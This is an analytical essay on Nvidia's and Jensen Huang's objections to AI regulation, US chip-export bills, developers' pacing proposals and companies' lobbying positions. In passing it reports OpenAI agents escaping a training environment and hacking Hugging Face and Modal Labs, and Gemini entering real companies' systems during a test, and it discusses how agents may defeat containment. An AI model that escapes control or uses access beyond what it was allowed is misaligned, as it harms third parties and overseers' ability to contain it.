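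The 0% claim is also hard to defend. Huang called predictions of catastrophe unscientific, but a prediction of zero risk needs evidence too. His advice on speed could still make sense if the risk were above zero, but only if it were extremely small. A 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million lives. His estimate also stops at 2030, so it is of little use in judging whether a law passed now would be useful in 2035.

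### Existing laws before new ones

*Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang, speaking in Scotland, argued that governments should regulate products rather than the underlying technology. He said healthcare and transport already have their own rules, and lawmakers should add to them when an AI product goes wrong in a way those rules don't cover.

There is a good argument for relying on existing regulators and courts. The same model might help a doctor read a scan and a student write an essay, with very different risks. A medical regulator knows more about the first use than a new AI agency would. Courts can also make companies pay for harm, and Huang told Klein that the potential civil and criminal liability was "incredible". He said developers are "companies with agency" that can decide not to launch an unsafe product.

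Competition can make it difficult for a developer to delay a release for more testing. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs three more months of testing. If both wait, each earns 10. If one releases early, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both release early, each earns 7. Each developer earns more by releasing early whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both waited than if both released early. Existing law solves this problem if a developer that releases early expects to pay more than 4 in damages, because it would then earn more by waiting.

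Damages are less effective at deterring the largest accidents, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm to the public is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion to prevent the accident, even though the public would gain far more than that. The threat of prison might still restrain its executives, if prosecutors could show that the executives had broken a law.

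AI can also cause harm before there is a product to regulate. According to Free Press Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model unexpectedly gained internet access during a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of three real companies. Google said Gemini stopped each intrusion when it identified the systems as real. Hacking laws may cover such cases, but a rule about how doctors or drivers use AI would not.

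Huang has compared releasing an AI model to releasing a car or an aircraft engine, which its maker should test properly first. In the United States, though, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve an engine before airlines can use it. The comparison therefore supports requiring AI tests by law at least as well as it supports leaving the decision to developers. Huang could reply that aviation regulators have decades of crash data and well-established tests, while AI regulators have neither. That would be a reason to write flexible rules or to wait for better tests.

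Huang also told CBS that the developers are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". He may have meant antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face a lawsuit alleging that they agreed to slow development and that the agreement's real purpose is to limit competition. Huang is right that an antitrust exemption could help large companies keep rivals out. But a legal duty to test models would not require an exemption, because the government would impose it on every developer.

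His view that existing law should come first is strongest when a company can pay for the harm and a court can trace it to a particular product. Much ordinary misuse of AI may meet those conditions, but the disasters that Amodei and Coxon warn about would not.

### Different laws in different states

Huang also argued against state AI laws during his December 2025 visit to Washington. "State-by-state AI regulation would drag this industry into a halt", he said, and he called it a national security concern. TechRadar counted bills in at least 30 states, with different standards for disclosure, bias, transparency and safety. Trump has backed a national standard that would override state laws.

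A developer normally offers the same model across the whole country, so one large state's rules can affect what everyone gets. Complying with many laws also costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs OpenAI or Google. If the costs drive start-ups out, the market becomes more concentrated, which is bad for customers as well as for Nvidia.

However, different laws do not always conflict. If three states require safety reports of different lengths, a developer can write one report that satisfies the strictest state. It has a much bigger problem if one state requires something that another forbids. Carmakers have faced separate emissions standards in California for decades and still sell cars in every state.

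The industry has not halted so far. The state AI laws that Nvidia lists in its filings took effect on 1 January 2026, and its revenue in the quarter to October was double the figure a year earlier. This is decent evidence against the literal claim of a halt, though only a few of the proposed laws were in force and a larger number could do more damage.

Even if the state laws did conflict, a federal law with its own safety requirements would remove the conflict and keep the protection. A supplier worried only about inconsistency should prefer such a law to one that only cancelled the state rules, which would remove the protection as well.

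### Safety through engineering

Huang describes AI safety as "good old-fashioned engineering". He accepts that there are real safety concerns, and told CBS that developers should put more engineering resources into safety and verification instead of frightening people.

Huang's example is the web browser. In the early years of the consumer internet, visiting a website could infect a computer with a virus. Engineers made browsers run each site in isolation, so it couldn't reach the rest of the machine. Huang told Fortune that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, need the same kind of sealed container. He said stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented every incident so far, including the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped a training environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company that Nvidia later moved to buy.

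Faster progress could also make AI safer. A more capable model may follow instructions more reliably, and engineers can use it to find software flaws or watch other agents for suspicious behaviour. If so, slowing AI would delay some of these safety tools.

The browser comparison has limits. A website contains code that someone wrote in advance, while an AI agent can try one approach after another until something works. Agents are also useful because they can reach other systems. A browser can keep a website away from someone's email without much loss, but an agent that handles email has to read it and send replies.

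Progress also makes agents better at escaping containment. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI has acknowledged that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely. Huang's argument holds only if containment improves at least as fast as agents' ability to defeat it, and if companies use the best methods even when they are slow or expensive. The escape of OpenAI's agents casts doubt on the second condition, because if Huang is right that known methods would have prevented it, one of the world's richest developers failed to use them.

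### Are developers' warnings a sales pitch?

At the Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, Huang said there was so much discussion of cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked.

Huang made his own sales pitch in the same speech. He said cybersecurity would probably be AI's next major use, because automated programming lets attackers exploit flaws faster and forces defenders to repair them faster, according to 鲍's *黄仁勋押注网络安全为AI下一个用例*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He added that there were responsible and less admirable ways to create demand, so he thought the security problem was real and that some companies were exploiting it.

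Ten days later, Huang made a broader accusation against people who warn of human extinction. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, the full version of the interview, he called their predictions irresponsible and said they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he admitted he didn't know their motives.

AI developers that warn about their models or support strict rules have plausible commercial motives. Calling a model dangerously powerful also advertises it. Strict rules could favour developers that can afford lawyers and testing teams, and keep out smaller rivals or the makers of open models. Critics likewise explain Nvidia's position by its commercial interests, and Stigler's theory of regulation predicts that established companies will seek this kind of barrier.

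Huang also finds it strange that developers keep building something they think could end civilisation. "If they believe that, they really ought to stop working on it", he told Fortune. But a developer may believe that if it stopped, competitors would build the same technology less carefully. It could hold that belief sincerely even if the reasoning is wrong or self-serving.

Coxon's case is hard to explain as marketing. He quit his job at Anthropic, accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". The fall in technology shares on 14 September also suggests that investors expected the calls for a slowdown to reduce spending on AI. This is weaker evidence against the marketing explanation, since a slowdown might hurt chip suppliers while protecting the leading developers from competition.

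If the warnings were mainly a sales pitch, we would expect them to increase before product launches and to come mostly from people with something to sell. Developers would also lose interest when a proposed rule would cost them money. Amodei has proposed independent safety evaluators inside frontier developers, which would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals, though a large company could bear this more easily than a small one.

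Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" (promoting a view that benefits his investments) but was also a genuine optimist about technology. Gordon thought Huang would be more credible if he spent more time on people's specific fears and explained why they should worry less.

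## The case for binding chip suppliers by law

Huang told the Senate that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply with it. Many people who want stricter rules agree, and conclude that any limit on chip sales has to be in the law because nobody should expect a supplier to limit its own sales.

Suppose a supplier can make a $100 million profit from a sale that carries a 1% risk of doing $50 billion of harm to the public. The expected harm is $500 million, five times the profit, but the supplier would bear very little of it, since a court would struggle to trace the damage to a particular shipment of chips. An executive who turned the sale down would have to explain the loss to shareholders, and a competitor might make the sale anyway. A law that binds every supplier removes both problems, at least in the countries that adopt it.

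This argument can hold even if executives are honest and not greedy, because sincere people can also misjudge risks that others bear. It depends on the risk being real and on the government judging that risk better than the supplier would. The government's judgment won't necessarily be better. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April and had begun to license them again by August.

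### Who wants binding rules

Congress is mainly concerned about China. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies can "be entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight", as Hendrix recorded. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) that Nvidia wants to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent". Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, helped introduce a bill to track exported chips.

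Someone can hold this view and still want American AI to advance as fast as possible. Scott, for example, described AI as a race the country must win. Warren wants to go beyond export controls. She told the same hearing that the United States needs to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", and promised to fight for that in the next Congress.

AI safety groups back some of the same bills for a different reason. If the United States is well ahead of China, its developers can stop to test a dangerous model without being overtaken. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for extending the American lead on the same grounds, that it would allow time to manage risks. But the lead helps in this way only if the United States is willing to slow down, and many politicians who vote for export controls are unwilling to do so.

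Some frontier developers want limits on chip exports and on their own work. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers that would use the chips.

### Why regulators look to chips

AI development also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are hard to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or a trained model in hours, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and a seller can refuse to deliver them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard version of this argument, which is that governments can use chips to see who is able to train powerful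 models, to steer computing power towards safer uses, and to enforce rules.

Few companies make advanced AI chips, which makes the suppliers easier to regulate. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so a system for checking how people use them would need only a few companies and governments to agree. Frontier training also takes tens of thousands of chips or more, in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town, so a developer can't easily hide it.

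This approach may become less effective as training methods improve. If the number of chips needed to train a model halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years, and many more buyers could afford it. Running a model can also take far fewer chips than training it, so limits on chips do little to stop people from using a dangerous model that is already available to download. Sastry and Heim also warn that badly designed controls could harm privacy and the economy and concentrate power, since an agency that decides who gets chips would greatly influence who can compete.

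### What five bills would require

Most of today's controls are regulations. These can change "at the whim of an administration", according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Five bills before Congress in 2025 and 2026 would put controls in statute or give the government new powers. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still pressing for at least four of them in November 2026.

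#### The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would require a supplier to offer its advanced data centre chips to American buyers before selling them to China or any other country on the US arms embargo list. The supplier would have to publish a notice and give those buyers at least 15 business days to respond. A buyer that asked for the chips would have another 15 business days to take real steps towards paying for them. The foreign customer could therefore wait about six weeks to learn whether the chips were available.

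The supplier would also have to certify several things:

- It has no backlog of American orders for that chip, or for a similar one that relies on the same production capacity.
- It can't reasonably foresee that the export will cause such a backlog, or reduce production for American buyers, in the next 12 months.
- It isn't offering foreign buyers a better price or better terms.

Without the certificate, officials would have to refuse the licence. The January 2026 rule on the H200 already contains a promise not to delay American orders, but the bill would cover every advanced chip and a later administration couldn't withdraw it.

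The second item could be very difficult for Nvidia. Under the bill, a supplier's statements to investors count as evidence of what it can foresee, and Nvidia has told investors that it expects demand to exceed supply until at least early 2028. Nvidia might be able to avoid the problem through the definition of a backlog, which includes only orders that the supplier can't fill within commercially standard delivery times. If a year's wait became standard, Nvidia could have many orders waiting up to a year without any of them counting as a backlog.

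Critics think the bill would hurt exports without helping American buyers much. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that it could weaken the global market for American chips. A customer who might lose an order to an American buyer at the last minute has a reason to look for another supplier.

#### The Chip Security Act: checking where chips are

A text published by the House China Select Committee would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Suppliers would have to use methods already feasible when the law passed. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, they would also have to tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or moved it from its licensed location, which would mean reporting on their own customers.

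A second stage could be more expensive. According to PolicyRisk, the department would spend up to a year studying further protections, including their cost and how easily someone could defeat them. It could then require suppliers to add the ones it chose within two years of finishing the study.

The meaning of "location verification" broadened as the bill developed. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, lists inspections at the buyer's site and regular certificates from an American company that controls the chips, as well as timed signals between a chip and a trusted server. A supplier might meet those terms for some customers without changing its hardware.

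The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that tracking features could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. Supporters reply that the features can be simple. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, says the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a supplier could still choose to install one. The clause may therefore do little to reassure foreign buyers who distrust American chips.

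#### The AI OVERWATCH Act: treating chips like weapons

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would give Congress a chance to stop individual chip sales. The Commerce Department would have to send two congressional committees each proposed licence for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba at least 30 days before approving it, along with the buyer's name and the number of chips. Officials would also have to certify that the buyer does not support its country's military or intelligence services, and that the sale would not reduce America's lead in total computing power.

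Khawam explains that the model is the law on arms exports, under which Congress can pass a resolution to block a sale. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s but have never blocked a sale that way. They have more influence before the formal notice, because the State Department generally waits if a senior committee member objects. A chip supplier would probably face delay, publicity and pressure on officials, but Congress is much less likely to block its sale by a vote.

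Other parts of the bill would cost suppliers more. The bill would cancel every existing licence for these sales and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The House version that Khawam describes would also require officials to refuse every application for the most powerful chips.

That ban would cover chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more. It would also cover any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that scores 4,800 or more, along with some weaker chips that have high performance for their size. The H200 scores about 15,800 and is older, so Nvidia could still apply to sell it. A new chip with the same performance would be illegal to sell to China. The ban would leave much less room for chips designed to fit just under a limit, as the H20 was.

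The GAIN and OVERWATCH bills would also benefit cloud companies, because an approved American company could send chips to most other countries without the usual licence if it kept control of them. Under the GAIN text, it would have to keep at least half its computing power in the United States, and owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. These provisions could increase a chip supplier's sales to the hyperscalers while making it harder to sell to their foreign competitors.

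#### The Remote Access Security Act: rented computing

According to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), US export law was written for goods that cross a border, and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not count cloud services as exports when the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled chip over a network in a way the department decides could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The chip's location wouldn't matter, so a company in Beijing could need a licence to rent processors in Virginia or Malaysia. The November 2026 rule on remote access instead works through licences for the chips and the data centres that hold them.

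The bill would not ban anything by itself. The department would have to keep two committees informed about planned rules, but wouldn't need their approval. Cloud companies would do most of the checking. If they lost Chinese customers and bought less equipment as a result, chip suppliers would lose sales.

#### The MATCH Act: the machines that make chips

The last bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would restrict the equipment China needs to make its own chips. US agencies would list the critical machines and the Chinese factories of concern within 60 days of enactment. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible 90-day extension. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines, in some cases because the machines contained even a tiny amount of controlled American material.

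The bill's main targets include ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The bill would also stop suppliers from servicing equipment at the listed factories. Chipmaking machines need frequent maintenance, so a servicing ban would affect machines that China bought years ago. The law would expire after five years.

Nvidia and AMD would not have to do anything new. They might benefit, because the factories that make Huawei's processors would be harder to expand. A law that binds one part of the chip supply chain can therefore protect another part from competition.

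### What the developers proposed in 2026

The five bills mostly concern who gets chips. Developers and their employees have also proposed rules on what AI companies do internally, and those rules could change how many chips the companies want.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. They had broken into two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face. Sam Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

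The statement asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to deliberately slow automated AI development. It explains that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want the ability to slow down later and did not call for a change of pace now.

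Verification tools could affect chip sales once they are in use, though building them would barely do so. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of proving that a group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones. Suppliers might have to build such checks into their processors or let others attach monitoring devices. The tools could also affect sales by making two governments more likely to agree to limits on training, since each could verify that the other was complying.

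Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a complete pause and set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most capable models.

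The first three would use some staff time and computing power, and would have little effect on chip orders unless a test led the government to block a model. The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. The developer's chips could do other work in the meantime.

Pacing could matter more, depending on the method. In September, Amodei suggested either capping the computing power that developers use for research or blocking models that become too capable for their safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards developers for making models safer, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Parekh notes that only a cap would directly reduce demand for chips.

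Amodei's plan could still affect suppliers indirectly. A government agency could block a developer's training run before it began, even inside the company, and the developer might then postpone its next chip order until it had better safeguards. If that took years, the effect on a supplier would be much like that of a cap.

Experience so far suggests that short pauses cost suppliers little. OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Nvidia's sales still grew by a fifth in the quarter that included the pause, although customers had placed many of those orders months earlier. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Both companies adopted these measures voluntarily and could drop them if competition intensified.

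### Supporters have interests too

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want Amodei to decide the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead has a reason to like rules that make it harder for competitors to overtake it.

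The details of a rule determine whether it would do that. If every developer had to wait 90 days between models, the leader would probably stay ahead. A capability threshold would stop the leader first and let the others catch up, unless the leader also had the best safeguards. So the thresholds Amodei prefers would be less convenient for Anthropic than a fixed wait, though he has proposed both.

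Karpf's objection is also a stronger argument against voluntary agreements than against legislation. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Amodei himself says big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. If he is right, lawmakers should be as suspicious of Anthropic's draft rules as they are of Nvidia's objections.

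Cloud companies could gain from the GAIN AI Act because the right to buy chips before Chinese customers is valuable during a shortage, and the companies with the most cash can use it most often. Warren said small businesses "shouldn't be forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants", according to ExecutiveGov. But the bill gives officials no power to favour one American buyer over another, so a start-up could still have to wait behind Microsoft.

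Other supporters have a commercial interest. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, argues for mandatory location checks, and GeoComply provides location-checking technology. American makers of chipmaking equipment already face US controls and would like their foreign competitors to face them too. The MATCH Act's Senate sponsors said in an announcement from Senator Pete Ricketts's office that the Act would level the playing field for American firms.

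These interests are a good reason to check who would benefit from each clause, but they don't make the underlying argument wrong. The employees who signed the July statement are harder to accuse of self-interest, since many technology workers are paid partly in shares, which could lose value if development slowed.

### Would the rules work?

Buyers have several ways around export controls. Smugglers often declare that chips are going to a permitted country, usually in Southeast Asia, and then ship them on to China, as ASF and GeoComply describe. A Chinese developer can also rent chips abroad or use Chinese ones. Each of the bills covers only some of these routes. A strict law that officials can't enforce may also hurt honest suppliers and leave smugglers with less competition.

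Even a partly enforced ban can greatly reduce the number of chips China gets. Khawam estimates that the January 2026 rule would allow China to buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year. If Congress banned those sales and smugglers delivered 200,000 chips, China would have nearly 700,000 fewer than the rule allowed. The actual reduction would be smaller while the Chinese government discourages purchases. Smuggled chips also cost more and come without reliable repairs, which matters when thousands of chips have to work together for months.

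A law can also become outdated. The GAIN AI Act would prevent officials from adding new technical tests to its definition of an advanced chip for three years, and the OVERWATCH Act would fix its limits for at least two years after the administration delivered its strategy. By then, an ordinary data centre chip might exceed a limit that only the best chips once exceeded. Supporters of the OVERWATCH Act want the limit to become outdated, because it would keep China's purchases at an old level while American chips improve. A fixed limit would be a poor way to regulate sales to Brazil or India, but the two bills mostly avoid this problem by applying their strictest rules only to a short list of countries.

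## Do companies' positions follow what they stand to lose?

If income explains what companies say about AI rules, companies that face different costs from the same rule should disagree about it, and a company should change its position when its costs change. The table lists ten companies along the supply chain, what they could lose or gain from the rules, and the positions they have taken.

| Company | What it could lose or gain | Documented position |
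|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Earns 93% of its revenue from data centres; sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, then stopped | Opposed the AI Diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act; lobbied against the AI OVERWATCH Act; rejects a general slowdown of AI |
| AMD | Earned 48% of its 2025 revenue from data centres; its MI325X comes under the same China licensing rule as Nvidia's H200 | Accepts some export controls; lobbied against the AI OVERWATCH Act |
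| Intel | Designs processors and also manufactures chips | |
| Broadcom | Helps to design Google's processors, so it depends on Google's spending | |
| Google | Designs AI chips, builds AI models and buys from Nvidia | Had taken no position on the GAIN AI Act by November 2025; Google DeepMind backed some slowdown |
| Amazon | Buys Nvidia's chips, designs its own and rents out both | Backed the GAIN AI Act in private; fought identity checks on cloud customers |
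| Microsoft | Buys Nvidia's chips, designs its own and rents out computing power | Backed the GAIN AI Act in public; asked for narrower identity checks on cloud customers |
| TSMC | Loses orders if its customers can sell fewer chips | |
| ASML | Could lose sales and servicing work in China under the MATCH Act | |
| Huawei | Gains customers when the US blocks Nvidia's sales to China; loses if Chinese factories can't get equipment | |

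An empty cell doesn't mean that the company is neutral, because companies often leave unpopular arguments to their trade association. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Intel belongs, lobbied hard against the GAIN AI Act, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. But an association's view is weak evidence of what any one member wants. ITI, a trade association with 80 member companies in hardware, software and cloud services, also opposed the bill in a letter to congressional leaders, and noted that the letter gave its members' collective opinion, not any single company's position (ITI, 2025).

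The revenue explanation clearly predicts the positions of some of the companies with empty cells. ASML should fight the MATCH Act and care much less about the GAIN AI Act. It had a lot at stake in July 2026, when senators planned to add the MATCH Act and two AI chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to an article on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Huawei should welcome limits on Nvidia's sales to China and object to limits on chipmaking machines.

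### Nvidia and AMD

AMD is the closest comparison with Nvidia, because it sells the same kind of product under the same export rules. In September 2026 both companies asked the White House to help remove or soften export provisions in the defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), which summarises a Politico report. They objected to the AI OVERWATCH Act and to proposed changes to the Chip Security Act. Both argued that broad limits would shut American companies out of a large market and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

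If companies' positions follow the revenue they stand to lose, AMD should resist less than Nvidia, because it earns a smaller share of its revenue from data centres. AMD took the same side as Nvidia, though the report doesn't show whether AMD lobbied as hard.

Data centre revenue is also a poor measure of what an export rule could cost a company, because the loss depends on how much the company could sell to the restricted countries. An extra $1 billion of sales to China would add about 3% to AMD's 2025 revenue, but only about 0.2% to the revenue Nvidia expects this financial year. AMD could therefore care more than Nvidia about a market of that size, even though it is less exposed to AI overall. The prediction that less exposed companies resist less cannot be judged without reliable figures for each company's expected sales in China.

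### Who backed the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips. The dispute over it is a better test because Nvidia and its customers had opposite interests.

Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they did too, the Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November 2025 (Business Recorder, *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*, 2025). Anthropic was also in favour, while Google and Meta had taken no position. Reuters could not immediately verify the story. About three weeks later, *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg article carried by TTNews, also described Microsoft and Amazon as supporters. The evidence is stronger for Microsoft, since Amazon's support was private and the Journal relied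 on unnamed sources.

Nvidia opposed the bill. A spokesperson said it was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" and would restrict competition worldwide, Transformer reported. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence legislation in December.

#### What the cloud companies stood to gain

The obvious benefit was access to chips. Gregory Allen, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told Transformer that Nvidia has had more willing buyers than chips since 2022, so every chip it sold to China would have been one that another customer couldn't buy. Nvidia responded to this kind of argument by saying that selling the H20 to China had no effect on its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund doubted that, because the H20 and Nvidia's better chips use the same components and factories.

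Microsoft and Amazon may have had little to gain from a right to buy chips first, however, if they lacked the space or power to use more of them. Brookings quoted remarks that both companies made to investors two weeks before the Journal's story. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "maybe the bottleneck is power", though he thought it might later become chips. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space or power in recent years, not processors.

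The bill's corporate supporters favoured its licence exemption for approved American companies with data centres abroad, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025). Even without a shortage, the exemption would have made it easier for them to expand abroad. The bill might also have slowed the Chinese cloud companies that compete with them for foreign customers.

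Microsoft's and Amazon's positions on the AI OVERWATCH Act could help show which benefit mattered more to them, because the act has a similar exemption but doesn't give American buyers the right to buy chips first. If the two companies supported it as strongly as they did the GAIN AI Act, they probably cared more about building data centres abroad than about getting scarce chips at home.

#### Why other buyers stayed out

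Google and Meta also buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, so if the theory is right, they should have supported the bill. Google had particularly little to lose. The U.S. Senate text would exempt chips that a company designs and makes "exclusively for internal use" from the priority rules. This exemption might cover some of Google's own processors, although it's unclear how officials would treat chips that Google rents to its cloud customers.

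Perhaps Google needed Nvidia's chips less because it has its own. Or buyers may have been afraid to annoy Nvidia. "They can move you to the back of the line", Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer. The same article noted that some people think Anthropic could risk speaking out because it also uses chips from Amazon and Google. Microsoft may be too large a customer for Nvidia to punish. If fear kept others quiet, more customers wanted the bill than said so publicly.

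The prediction that buyers competing for chips will favour export limits is therefore partly right. Two of the four hyperscalers supported limits, perhaps for a different reason, and the other two took no side. Nobody can yet test whether this support will fade when supply catches up with demand.

Even if every company's position matched what it stands to lose, that would prove little with so few companies. If Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had each chosen a side by tossing a coin, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three matched the theory. A match also wouldn't show why they chose as they did, because Microsoft may sincerely believe that selling advanced chips to China is dangerous.

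### When the rules fall on cloud companies

A company that wants to limit China's access to American computing power for national security reasons should also accept some limits on its own business. Amazon and Microsoft have been much less enthusiastic about limits on their own business.

In 2023 the Biden administration planned to make cloud companies check their users' identities, partly to stop hackers from renting American servers. Amazon helped lead a report to the president criticising the policy, according to The Record. In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have made cloud companies collect details about foreign customers and report suspicious activity. The US government could have used the rule to cut off one of the main ways that Chinese companies reach American AI chips, Fortune (2024) reported. Microsoft asked the department to remove "burdensome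 and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

The Remote Access Security Act caused similar concern. CM Trade Law warned that it could seriously disrupt cloud companies' compliance systems, which for nearly twenty years have been based on the idea that renting out computing power is not an export. ITI argued that the bill could make American companies less competitive and that Congress should at least narrow it.

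Two companies that supported a law restricting Nvidia's sales had earlier resisted rules that would make their own sales harder. This fits the revenue explanation better than the GAIN dispute does on its own, because the companies' concern about China is roughly the same in both cases, but the cost of the rule falls on their supplier in one and on them in the other.

There are reasonable grounds for treating the rules differently. The identity checks would also have affected customers from friendly countries, and cloud companies worried that customers would move to competitors in countries without such checks. Microsoft also asked for a narrower rule rather than rejecting the whole idea. But Nvidia makes similar arguments about export controls. If these arguments are good reasons to limit rules on cloud companies, they should also be taken seriously when a chip supplier makes them.

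### Why developers and Nvidia disagreed about pacing

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops frontier models, supported some kind of slowdown in AI development, but their industry's main chip supplier rejected it. According to Hsiao's *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (2026), the developers wanted a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight that they said they could not arrange alone. Gonzalez's *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called for regulation in the United States and an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

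#### One company's cost is another's income

Developers' spending on computing power is income for Nvidia. Suppose two developers each spend $20 billion a year on chips for new models, mainly because the other does. If only one cuts its spending to $10 billion, it saves $10 billion but may lose customers to its competitor. If both make the cut, each saves $10 billion and neither falls behind, but their supplier loses $20 billion in sales unless other customers buy the chips.

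If companies' positions follow what they stand to lose, that would explain why developers want a slowdown that covers everyone and why Nvidia doesn't. Critics of Anthropic have pointed out that a coordinated slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead.

But developers could lose a lot as well. They raise money from investors who expect rapid growth, and some of the proposals would let a government agency block their most valuable new products. That developers asked for this doesn't fit a simple version of the revenue explanation, in which companies oppose any rule that burdens them.

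#### Different information and different liability

Developers also see dangerous behaviour in their models before anyone else, and they have to explain it. Altman used to argue that regulation would hold back AI companies, according to Hong. He began talking about pacing in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into two companies. OpenAI's need for chips hadn't suddenly fallen that month, so the incident explains the timing better than the company's computing bill.

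The incident may have changed Altman's beliefs about the risk, but it also changed OpenAI's commercial position. A company whose agents hack another business can face lawsuits and angry customers, while a court is unlikely to hold the chipmaker responsible. Nvidia could be less worried than OpenAI about such accidents because it knows less about the models or because it would pay less for the damage.

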